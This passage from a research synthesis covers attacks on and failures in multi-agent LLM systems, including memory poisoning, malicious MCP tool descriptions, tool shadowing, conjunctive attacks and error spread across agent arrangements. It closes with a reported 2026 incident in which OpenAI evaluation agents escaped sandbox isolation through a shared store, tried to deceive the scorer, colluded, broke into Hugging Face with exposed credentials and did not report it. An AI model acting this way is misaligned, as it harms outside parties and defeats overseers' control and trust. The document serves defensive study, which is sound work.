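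Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, distinguish two ways to attack an agent through its memory. The attacker can store a malicious record, or can manipulate retrieval so that the agent fetches the wrong record when it needs a fact. They recommend treating every memory store as a trust boundary, which means checking what agents write to it and read from it. In another attack they describe, a long, harmless conversation fills the model's limited context until the safety instructions at the beginning drop out, and the attacker then makes the hostile request.

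An attacker can write to an agent's memory without access to the database. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary queries and injected its records 98.2% of the time. That rate measures only whether a false record gets into memory, which is easier than getting an agent to act on it weeks later. Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tests attacks accumulating over several sessions. The delayed payment to the fraudster is therefore plausible, but its success rate in a working system is mostly unknown.

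### Malicious tools

The fraudster might instead offer the company a free tool. Agents read the descriptions of their MCP tools, so a hostile author can reach an agent through a description without sending it any message.

In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, which is on the programme of the 2026 DSN conference, Li and Gao (2025) tested what such descriptions can do. They connected four widely used applications that act as harnesses (Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop) to servers they had written. Using three models from 2024 and 2025, they ran each attack five times on each of ten combinations of application and model. They wanted to know whether the attacks were feasible, and five runs are too few to give precise success rates.

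In one test, Li and Gao used a tool for adding two numbers whose description included an instruction to read a private login key from the user's computer and pass it as an extra argument. Across attacks that abused an application's built-in functions in this way, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 35 of their runs, and GPT-4o complied in 7 of 15. When the instruction was in a fake error message instead, GPT-4o complied in 14 of 15. The error message was also harder for a person to notice, because the applications don't display it.

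The newer models were easier to exploit here than GPT-4o, perhaps because they follow detailed instructions more closely. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes described the instructions as abnormal in its visible reasoning but followed them anyway.

A malicious tool can cause harm even if no agent ever calls it. Li and Gao use the term *tool shadowing* for attacks in which one tool's description changes how the model uses another tool. They added a line about e-mail recipients to the description of a tool that adds numbers. When a user later asked the model to send an e-mail, it replaced the recipient's address with the attacker's. Most combinations of application and model were vulnerable. Three of the four applications hid the details of the call by default, so the user saw only that the e-mail had been sent. Claude Desktop blocked some calls, but at other times it displayed a refusal and made the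 call anyway.

If the invoice group installed a currency converter with such a description, the payments agent could send money to the wrong account without ever using the converter. Li and Gao tested one agent at a time, so their results don't measure what happens when five agents load the same server. A shared server would at least put the attacker's text in five contexts, including the reviewer's.

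Some problems were in the applications. When two servers offered a tool with the same name, Cursor always ran the one listed first, even if the model had chosen the other. An attacker could exploit this by giving a malicious tool the same name as a legitimate one, such as "send_payment". The same problem could occur without an attacker if a company connected to two banks whose tools shared a name.

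### How a malicious tool gets installed

Developers often find MCP servers in public registries, some of which are little more than lists of links. Li and Gao collected 67,057 server entries from six registries in mid-2025 and looked for ways to take over servers that people already trusted. They found 1,379 dead links in four of the registries. For 212 of these, the owner's GitHub account no longer existed, so anyone could register the name and put up a new server at the old address. Another 304 servers could be taken over in a similar way because their owners had renamed their accounts. Li and Gao also found nine GitHub access tokens in published configuration examples, and five of the tokens still worked.

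Actual attacks were much rarer than opportunities for them. The scanning tool MCPInspect found exploitable flaws in the code of 833 servers but suspicious descriptions in only 18. Such a scan can miss cleverly worded descriptions and can't find text that a server's author adds afterward.

Later changes are common. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry as of August 2026. Among servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised between versions, and 40.6% had done so silently. In 4.2% of cases, the server kept its name in the registry but sent its users' requests to a different host, and the protocol doesn't notify clients that have already installed it. Most of these changes are probably ordinary maintenance, and the census doesn't show how many were hostile. But a company that inspects a converter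 when installing it still knows little about what its agents will read six months later.

### Harm assembled from harmless parts

In a conjunctive attack, the attacker splits a hostile instruction into fragments that each look innocent. The fraudster could put one half in the invoice and the other in the covering e-mail. If one agent reads the invoice, another reads the e-mail and the orchestrator combines their reports, the full instruction first appears inside the company's own system.

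Information can leak in the same way, through a combination of answers that are each permitted. Suppose employees may ask the records agent which department ordered a service, and may ask the payments agent which firms the company paid this week. Neither answer is secret. But if the personnel department ordered legal advice and the payment went to a firm that specialises in mass redundancies, the two answers together reveal a secret plan to cut jobs. Yang and colleagues cite work showing that agents can leak protected information this way even when each view is permissible.

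Checking only the system's final answer would miss much of the leakage, because private data also passes through agents' internal messages, where a compromised agent can read it. AgentLeak, one of the benchmarks in the review, measures this internal leakage. Other attacks extract the agents' instructions and tool lists, or reveal from outside the system how the agents are connected, which would help an attacker decide which agent to target first.

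### How often attacks succeed

Most of the mechanisms described so far come from separate experiments with different systems and targets. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested six attacks on a common set of tasks. It used groups of four agents for each of five fields (news, education, finance, health care and law) and 300 test cases, ten for each attack in each field. The agents had 211 simulated tools, some of them malicious. The attacker knew the agents' roles and tools but nothing about the models behind them.

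Ten models ran the cases in three arrangements from AutoGen. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator assigns the work; in Round Robin, the agents take turns in a fixed order; and in Swarm, each agent chooses who goes next. A language model judged the logs, supported by checks on which tools had run. The table gives each attack's average success rate across the ten models.

| Attack | Magentic-One | Round Robin | Swarm |
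|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile instruction added to the user's request | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| Request falsely attributed to someone in authority | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Hostile instruction in data that an agent reads | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| One agent behaves in a Byzantine way | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Agents contradict one another on purpose | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Agents collude | 4% | 13% | 3% |

The high rates at the top are the least surprising because the hostile instruction is part of the user's request, and agents are built to do what users ask. These rates are relevant to the employee who submits expenses. The invoice fraudster depends on data that an agent reads, and the orchestrated arrangement did better against attacks of this kind. The choice of model made an even larger difference. Under Magentic-One, the attack succeeded in 8% of cases with GPT-4o and 58% with a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek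 model.

A low success rate doesn't mean that the agents recognised the attack. When agents running under Magentic-One encountered hostile data, they refused in fewer than 4% of cases, and most of the remaining runs were classed as attempting the task and failing. The low figures for collusion are partly due to the scoring, since in several cases only one of the colluding agents did its part. In another case, an agent flagged a request to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious, and then deleted them.

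The software around the model also affected the results. Kavathekar and colleagues repeated the cases with seven of the models in another framework, CrewAI. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 14 out of 100 for safety when its agents took fixed turns in AutoGen and 91 in CrewAI's sequential arrangement, largely because it refused more often. This was an extreme case; GPT-4o rose from 25 to 38, and one of the Qwen models scored slightly lower in CrewAI. They suggest that attackers have less room to redirect agents in CrewAI because it assigns tasks to them in advance.

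All ten models are well behind the current leaders, so the percentages are out of date. The pattern across attacks may hold for longer, though Li and Gao's results give reason not to assume that newer models resist every attack better.

### Does the harm need more than one agent?

TAMAS shows that attacks succeed against groups of agents, but it can't show that being in a group made the agents more vulnerable, because it tested none of its cases on a single agent.

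Yang and colleagues propose removing the interaction between agents to see whether the harm persists, shrinks or disappears. Suppose a tester sends the hostile invoice 100 times to the invoice group, which pays the fraudster 30 times. The tester then sends it 100 times to one agent that does the whole job with the same model and tools.

- If the single agent also pays about 30 times, the group *inherited* the weakness, and the company should look at the model or the payment rules.
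- If the single agent pays 10 times, the interaction *amplified* a weakness that already existed.
- If the single agent never pays, the harm is *composition-induced* and comes from combining the agents.

The single agent might also pay 50 times, in which case dividing the work helped. Yang and colleagues stress that interaction doesn't always make a system less secure.

Some harms, such as those involving collusion or voting, can occur only among multiple agents. To study these *structurally multi-agent* effects, the tester has to keep the group and vary the relationship in question, for example by closing the channel through which two agents could coordinate.

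The comparison with a single agent is hard to interpret because merging five agents into one also changes how much text the model reads at once, what it remembers and which tools it can reach. A narrower test would keep all five agents and block only the intake agent's free-text notes. If the fraudulent payments stopped, the notes would be the attack's likely route.

Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution is a security evaluation of multi-agent systems. Of these, 21 studied effects that could be inherited or amplified, and only 6 compared the group with a single agent. Thirty-six works, some of them also among the 21, studied effects that have no meaningful single-agent version, but only 12 of the 36 varied the relationship they were studying. Twenty of the 44 recorded full traces of the agents' actions, but only one explicitly mapped which events depended on which.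 Without such a map, a trace can show that a false account number passed through a records agent but not that the payment depended on it.

Success rates from different studies are also hard to compare. Thirteen of the 44 works calculate an "attack success rate", but they count different things. MINJA's 98.2% is how often false records entered memory, while the 27% in TAMAS is how often hostile data led a group of agents to a harmful action. The gap between these figures doesn't show that poisoning a memory is more dangerous than sending a hostile document.

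### Where the evidence is strong and where it is thin

Yang and colleagues group the attacks into eight recurring paths and list representative studies for each. The table counts these studies. The established studies had passed peer review or received at least ten citations, and the rest are newer.

| Attack path | Established studies | Newer studies |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile coordination and manipulated group decisions | 13 | 10 |
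| Spread and persistence | 11 | 8 |
| Leakage between agents | 11 | 4 |
| Delegation and escalated authority | 10 | 9 |
| Hostile or combined inputs | 10 | 5 |
| Rerouted messages and changed roles | 7 | 7 |
| Redirected goals | 4, on related effects | 3 |
| Exhausted resources and disabled controls | 1 | 2 |

Many teams have produced delegation hijacking and spread between agents in different systems, so there is good evidence that these attacks are possible. The evidence that interaction between agents causes the harm is weaker, because few studies removed that interaction for comparison. Conjunctive attacks are an exception, since researchers in one study tested the fragments separately as well as together and could attribute the harm to the combination.

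Redirected goals are difficult to study because agents' behaviour changes for many reasons. A group may become less accurate after a long exchange, for example, without its goal having been redirected. Yang and colleagues ask for a stated objective, a boundary that the system may not cross, and evidence that interaction caused the system to cross it. For the invoice group, the boundary could be "never pay without a records check". A study would then have to show that a hostile agent's messages led the others to skip the check and keep skipping it. There is little direct evidence of such lasting changes.

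CORBA is the only established study on the list that covers resource exhaustion. Nobody has shown systematically how easily an attacker could use up a shared budget, overload an orchestrator or disable the monitoring that all the other agents rely on. The lack of studies may only reflect what researchers have chosen to work on, not how hard these attacks are. Trying to exhaust a company's resources by sending it ten thousand long invoices, for example, takes much less skill than hijacking a chain of delegation.

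The evaluations also provide little evidence about systems that strangers can join. In 42 of the 44 works, the set of agents was fixed before the run began, and the other two allowed limited creation of new agents under one administrator. The invoice group has five known agents and one owner, so the published tests fit it fairly well. They would fit less well if the company let suppliers' agents submit invoices and negotiate payment dates.

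## How far does a fault spread, and does the arrangement of the agents matter?

The misread €125,000 passed through the whole invoice group, but many errors stop after a step or two. How far an error spreads depends on how often agents make or repeat mistakes, how often those mistakes are caught, and which agents can message which others. Two simple models, one for a chain of work and one for contagion, give rough estimates.

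### Errors along a chain

Suppose an invoice passes through five steps, each correct 95% of the time. If errors are independent, all five steps are correct about 77% of the time (0.95^5), so nearly one invoice in four has at least one error. Adding a check after each step that catches and repairs 80% of the errors would cut each step's error rate from 5% to 1% and make the whole chain about 95% reliable (0.99^5).

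A single check at the end would do just as well if it caught and repaired 80% of the invoices that went wrong, since 95.5% would then come out right. It is likely to catch fewer, because it is far from where most errors enter. Repairs also take more work at the end, since an error in the first step may mean redoing all five.

The assumption that errors are independent matters more for the checks than for the steps. If every agent failed on the same 5% of invoices, the chain would get 95% of all invoices right instead of 77%. But the checks would catch fewer errors, since a checker that runs on the same model as the worker may fail on the same invoices. If the checks caught only 20% of errors, the five independent steps would be about 82% reliable.

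The model also leaves out false alarms. A check that wrongly stops 2% of correct steps would stop about one correct invoice in ten by the end of the chain.

### Contagion

The chain model describes work that moves in one direction. When agents talk back and forth, a false claim can spread more like an infection. The number of contacts each agent has, multiplied by the chance of passing the claim to each contact, estimates how many others each affected agent will pass it to on average. The claim tends to grow if this average is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. With four contacts and a chance of 0.2, the first agent passes the claim to 0.8 others on average, who pass it to 0.64 more, then 0.51. With a chance of 0.4, those numbers become 1.6, 2.56 and about 4.1, though the first agent still has a 13% chance of convincing none of its four contacts. Self-copying attacks raise this average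 by telling each agent that reads the text to repeat it.

This calculation assumes an endless supply of agents that haven't yet met the claim, and it gives each affected agent only one round in which to pass it on. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, use a fuller model. In each round, an agent that has adopted a false claim drops it with probability δ, and each neighbour that holds the claim has a probability β of passing it on. Early on, the claim spreads if

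β × ρ > δ

where ρ, the spectral radius, measures how strongly the network can feed a message back into itself. For five agents, ρ is 4 if everyone can message everyone else, 2 in a star with two-way links, and 0 in a one-way chain. At β = 0.2, a claim will grow in the fully connected group unless agents drop it at least 80% of the time in each round. In the star, 40% is enough.

The simple calculation with four contacts assumes that every agent drops the claim after one round (δ = 1). Agents that keep old messages in their context or save them to memory hold the claim for longer. If they have only a one-in-four chance of dropping it each round (δ = 0.25), a β of 0.2 is enough for it to spread through the fully connected group, since 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, well above 0.25.

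The zero for a one-way chain means only that a claim can't circulate and build up, but the claim can still go straight from the intake agent to the payments agent.

Xie and colleagues planted false claims in groups of agents and found the values of β and δ that best matched the spread.

| Arrangement | β | δ | Share of agents holding the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
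| Chain of layers | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Decentralised mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

Agents almost never dropped a claim once they had adopted it. The claim reached nearly every agent in all three arrangements, although it spread more slowly in the mesh. The curves fit the data closely, but Xie and colleagues chose the two values to match those same data. The equation can therefore describe such a spread, but the fit doesn't show that it can predict a new one.

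The equation also treats all agents as alike and their attempts at persuasion as independent. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that a group's safety depends on how its agents interact rather than on model size, and that larger models tend to worsen the spread of errors. It reports that groups of large models reached near-total consensus with almost no correction of errors, while small models kept more independence. It suggests that more capable models write more persuasive explanations, so other agents defer to them more readily. If that holds generally, better models would make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes would spread to other agents.

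### One faulty agent in six systems

The best-known experiment on how agents are arranged is in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025). Huang, Zhou and colleagues made one agent faulty at a time, without telling the others, and measured how much the group's results got worse.

The faults came from two methods, AutoTransform and AutoInject. AutoTransform uses a language model to rewrite an agent's instructions so that it keeps doing its job but introduces errors that are hard to notice. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and corrupts the messages it sends. By default, it alters every message from the faulty agent and introduces errors into 20% of the lines or sentences. AutoInject gives more control, because an agent told to make mistakes in 20% of its lines doesn't reliably do so.

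The six systems had three kinds of structure. In the *linear* ones, MetaGPT and Self-collaboration, work passes one way from agent to agent. In the *flat* ones, Camel and SPP, all communication goes both ways. In the *hierarchical* ones, MAD and AgentVerse, one agent sits above others that also talk to each other; in MAD, for example, a judge decides between two debaters. The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 sentences to translate and 80 comparisons between chatbot answers. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 in one set of experiments and GPT-4o in another.

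| Structure | GPT-4o, no fault | GPT-4o, rewritten instructions | GPT-4o, corrupted messages | Average drop, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 67.2 | 30.1 | 44.1 | 23.7 |
| Flat | 67.5 | 56.9 | 60.5 | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | 67.8 | 60.8 | 64.0 | 5.5 |

The published abstract gives the drops as percentages, but they are points on a 0-to-100 scale. Relative to the original scores, the drops are about 39%, 17% and 9%.

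Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to its top agent, which sees several answers to the same subtask and can pick a better one. In a chain, the next agent usually has only one answer to work from. The damage also varied by task, averaging 22.6 points for programming but only 4.7 for translation, since one wrong line can break a program, while a translation is still usable if a sentence is slightly worse.

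The ranking probably reflects more than structure. There were only two systems of each kind, and they also differed in their roles, prompts and number of agents. Self-collaboration and SPP did only the programming task, the most fragile of the four, while both hierarchical systems did all four.

A follow-up experiment came closer to isolating the effect of structure. Four GPT-3.5 agents answered the arithmetic questions, arranged either as a star with a leader or as a fully connected group. The star's score fell from 36 points to 30 with rewritten instructions and to 28 with corrupted messages. The connected group's score fell from 28 to 20 and 16, respectively. The connected group lost more both times, but the test had only 50 questions, worth two points each, so the difference was one question with rewritten instructions and two with corrupted messages.

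The hierarchy also did best with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Which of the other two did worse depended on the fault. With rewritten instructions, the linear systems lost 61.9 points and the flat ones 37.8. With corrupted messages, the flat systems lost 40.2 points and the linear ones 35.1.

Adding checks helped at least as much as a better structure. Huang and colleagues told each agent to challenge the messages it received, and added an inspector that read and corrected every message. With GPT-3.5, corrupted messages cut the linear Self-collaboration system's programming score from 76.2 to 40.9. With both checks, it scored 73.8. The two hierarchical systems, with the same fault and no added checks, scored 53.7 and 49.4. They had scored lower than Self-collaboration even without the fault, so the comparison is uneven, but it suggests that a linear system with good checks can outperform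 a hierarchical one without them.

### Designing the network for random failures

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, reached a different view of the best arrangement, using a different kind of fault. Their agents answer a question, revise their answers over two more rounds after reading those of their neighbours, and then take a majority vote. In every round, each agent has a probability p of giving a random answer. If F(p) is the group's accuracy at that failure rate, its resilience is

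R = (1 / F(0)) × ∫₀¹ F(p) dp

A score of 0.85 means that the group keeps 85% of its normal accuracy, averaged over all failure rates from 0% to 100%. In tests on 30 random networks, resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links.

Since agents and links cost money, Zhou, Liu and colleagues then looked for the best network with a fixed number of each. They trained a small language model to propose networks and a second model to predict their resilience, because measuring it directly could take hours. Another model then rewrote each agent's prompt, using past cases in which neighbours had corrected or misled the agent. The new prompts included instructions to use what others got right but to watch for misleading information.

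This method scored highest in all 27 combinations of task, group size and number of links, but its lead over the next-best method varied a lot. It scored 0.822 to 0.731 on chess moves with 10 agents and 20 links, and 0.815 to 0.813 on general-knowledge questions with 15 agents and 45 links.

The prompts may have mattered more than the network. On mathematics problems, two methods that improved only the prompts and used random networks scored between 0.72 and 0.85, while a rival method that designed the network but used plain prompts scored between 0.48 and 0.57. But on chess, these methods scored about the same. When Zhou, Liu and colleagues removed either half of their own method, resilience fell on all three tasks.

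In one example with 10 agents and 10 links, the method produced a network in which every agent had the same number of links and none was in charge. That suits random failures, because random answers tend to differ, so a few agents with the same correct answer can win the vote. More links would not help with a common-cause failure like the €125,000 misreading, where the agents all agree on the wrong amount.

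### Does a group multiply errors by 17?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of group on ordinary tasks, without adding faults. The tools, prompts and computing budget were kept the same. The study covers 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, across nine models and six benchmarks. Its figures for "error amplification" are easy to repeat but also easy to misread.

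| Arrangement | How it works | Error amplification in the logs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with one another | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs agents that can also talk to one another | 5.1 | 45.2% |
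| Centralised | An orchestrator directs the agents and checks their outputs | 4.4 | 46.3% |

The figure of 17.2 cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent, since the single agent already failed more than half its tasks. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a more general reason. If n agents do separate subtasks with independent errors, and any surviving error spoils the result, the group can fail at most n times as often as one agent. The independent groups had three agents, so the limit would be 3.

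The 17.2 figure is instead an estimate, based on the text in the logs, of the extra computation caused by coordination failures. That is an odd measure for agents that don't coordinate, and the study records no coordination failures for them. Kim and colleagues also compared task failure rates directly and found that groups failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Once they accounted for other features of the arrangements, the amplification figure had no detectable effect of its own on performance (p = 0.66).

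The breakdown by type of error gives better evidence for central checking. Agents left out information they needed in 24.1% of cases when they worked independently and 8.3% when an orchestrator combined their work. In the invoice group, an orchestrator might detect that the second page, with its €200 deduction, is missing. The hybrid arrangement had more coordination failures than the centralised one (12.4% compared with 1.8%), probably because its rules were more complicated.

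The task often mattered more than how the agents were arranged. On financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations in parallel, centralised groups scored 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. On a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the one before, they scored 28.2%, compared with 56.8% for a single agent. The agents in these groups used their limited budget to tell each other things that a single agent could look up.

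### More links or a central coordinator

Every link gives agents another chance to correct an error, but it can also spread the error. If the reviewer in the invoice group could open the original invoice, it could see that the amount was €1,250, but it would also read the fraudster's small print, which until then only the intake agent had seen.

A central orchestrator can limit how far a fault spreads between workers. Suppose a false claim gets one chance to cross each link and succeeds with probability 0.2. In a star of one orchestrator and four workers, a claim that starts with a worker reaches the orchestrator with probability 0.2 and each of the other three workers with probability 0.04, so it spreads to 0.32 other agents on average. In a fully connected group of five, it spreads to an average of 0.8 other agents in the first round of messages alone. The star's figure would be lower still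 if the orchestrator checked what it relays, or if rules blocked messages or quarantined agents.

If the claim starts with the orchestrator, though, the star's figure also rises to 0.8, and no other agent stands between the source and the workers. The orchestrator is also a single point of failure for ordinary outages, since nothing gets paid when it stops. A spare orchestrator would solve that problem, but if the spare took over the same records, it wouldn't help much with a false belief.

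Huang and colleagues saw signs that a fault does more damage in the agent giving orders. Their main experiments put the fault in an agent that did the work, such as a coder. When they moved it to the agent giving orders, programming scores fell further, from 29.3 to 25.3 in Camel and from 26.8 to 22.0 in MetaGPT. In AgentVerse, they rewrote the instructions of two agents at once. The group scored 14 on the arithmetic questions with a faulty solver and critic, but 2 with a faulty solver and planner. The hierarchy's small average drop of 5.5 points is therefore weak evidence of what happens when the leader is faulty.

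Central checking also takes time. Kim and colleagues' centralised groups needed about 28 turns per task, compared with 7 for a single agent. An orchestrator can also check only what passes through it. In the invoice group, a false account number can go through shared memory without appearing in a message.

### Why the rankings differ

These studies appear to disagree about which arrangement is best, but they tested different things.

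| Study | Fault | Measure | What did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | One agent makes subtle errors | Points lost | A leader above agents that talk to each other |
| Zhou, Liu and colleagues | Any agent may answer at random | Share of accuracy kept | More links, with no agent in charge |
| Kim and colleagues | Ordinary mistakes | Tasks completed on a fixed budget | Depends on the task |
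| Xie and colleagues | A false claim that agents repeat | Share of agents that adopt it | Slowest spread in the mesh |

The best arrangement can depend on whether systems are compared by their normal score or by how far it drops when an agent is faulty. With GPT-3.5 and no faulty agent, Huang and colleagues' hierarchical systems scored 53.0, slightly below the linear ones at 55.6. A company that rarely sees faults might prefer the higher normal score, while one that moves large sums might accept a lower score for a smaller drop. Zhou, Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off when they designed their groups for accuracy instead of resilience, and resilience fell slightly.

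Arrangements with the same name can also work differently. Kim and colleagues' independent agents did not vote, so one bad output went straight into the result. If they had, the three agents could have overruled a lone mistake. A "hierarchical" system can have a judge that chooses between rival answers or a manager that hands out separate jobs, and only the judge has a second answer to compare. The invoice group's orchestrator is closer to a manager, so the group would probably gain less than MAD did.

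The ranking of arrangements may not hold from one generation of models to the next. Kim and colleagues built a formula that correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. They then tested it on web research with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. It predicted that the hybrid arrangement would do best for all three, but a centralised or decentralised group did better each time.

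## What happened when agents meant to be isolated began to work together?

In all the arrangements compared so far, designers chose how the agents were linked. In July 2026, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents that were each supposed to work alone found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two reports on the incident came out on the same day in August. OpenAI wrote a technical report on what had happened in its own systems. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

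### The task and the boundary

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a secret string. Some tasks are impossible because the specified weakness doesn't allow a break-in, and 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests had never been solved by any model. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. To measure the models' full ability, it left out the safeguards used in its public products.

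Each agent ran in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no direct internet connection. The agents needed software packages for this work, so OpenAI let them fetch these from an internal store that many sandboxes shared. As METR understands it, the store wasn't designed to keep users from seeing one another's activity or communicating, and an agent could leave text there for others to read.

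Each sandbox was meant to be a fault containment region. The agents were not meant to be linked, but the store could connect any two of them, as shared memory does in the invoice group.

### From a request for help to an attack

The main message board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent that had judged its task impossible asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

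Within hours, the agents had found a general way to produce the secret strings. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the strings, so they spent the following days looking for ways to deceive it. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* points out that they were trying to defeat a control that did not exist, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how the strings were obtained.

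The group became quite organised. One agent with a large remaining budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of the 30 agents METR sampled had received work that traced back to it. Agents agreed on words for pausing or vetoing an action. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, though at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

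On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

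The attack slowed before OpenAI detected it. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### Two months of missed signals

OpenAI's report includes several earlier signs of trouble.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
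| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note in the store asking for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the store |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the message board, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity brings down the store; OpenAI finds the intrusion and rebuilds the store |
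| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents start new message boards in the rebuilt store |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | An alert reveals a further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack on Hugging Face |

The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's machines almost eight days before the alert of 19 July. The missed signals were partly an organisational failure. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says its existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for detection and response in early July.

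In the July repair, OpenAI treated the episode as a software flaw. It blocked the vulnerable functions, removed a shared credential from new work and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Agents could still leave text in the store, and the models still tended to do so. OpenAI found that training had, in rare cases, rewarded improvised communication between agents. Some of the agents that started the July board ran on a model trained while the earlier board existed, and rebuilding the store deleted the old messages without removing what that model had learned.

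### Harm beyond the company's own systems

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The companies connected the agents to the break-in on 20 July, when credentials OpenAI had found among the agents' files matched ones Hugging Face knew an intruder had taken.

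OpenAI says the incident had no effect on its customers' data or its products. A dependability analysis that considered only the system's users could therefore have missed the harm. It fell on three outsiders who had not agreed to take part in the test: Hugging Face, a customer of the cloud provider Modal, and the holder of an account with a storage service.

The invoice group could fail in the same way. If the records agent found a supplier's password in an e-mail and used it to look up an order in the supplier's own system, the company's log might show only a successful lookup. The supplier could more easily recognise the intrusion, but might not know whom to contact about it.

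### A shared cause, or a fault that spread?

About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were also under the same pressure, since 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22% that no model had solved. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

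This looks like a common-cause failure. Agents also came up with some of the same ideas separately. The main board's founder started it without knowing that another board already existed, and two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently.

But there is also evidence that the attack spread from agent to agent. Participation rose from about 20% of agents on the board to over 90% after one agent found a way to read Hugging Face's files and shared the method. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time.

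The two explanations call for different remedies. Closing the channel would stop discoveries from spreading, but thousands of agents would still be inclined to look for a way out. Removing the impossible tasks would reduce that inclination but leave the channel open. Measuring how much the channel and the impossible tasks each contributed would require the comparison that Yang and colleagues recommend, with the same models and tasks but no shared store.

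### What were the agents trying to do?

The chains of thought in the agents' transcripts (the reasoning text a model writes as it works) show that many agents recognised the attack as outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided not to take part because the activity was malicious. METR's search found only three to six cases in which an agent considered reporting the activity to people outside the group, and none of those agents reported it.

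Their motive is less certain. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's report also describes an attempt to find solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or records of earlier attempts, so at least 86 expressed both. In METR's breakdown by primary motive, about 60% of agents were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or earlier attempts. A language model assigned these labels, and METR didn't have time to check them closely.

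In October, Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, relaying a Fortune article, described the attack as an attempt to hide cheating. It also reported an analysis by Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors, who found that an agent caught cheating received the same failing mark as one that admitted failure. Knox thinks this is probably one of the reasons for the behaviour.

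These accounts overlap, but the best fix depends on which one explains more of the behavior. If the agents were mainly looking for solutions, hiding the solutions better would help. If they were trying to pass a test they couldn't pass honestly, giving them credit for reporting that a task is impossible might help more.

### How reliable is the record?

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says the removals were not important to its conclusions, except where marked. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the quality of OpenAI's response. A commenter on the report's LessWrong post, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called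 the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has.

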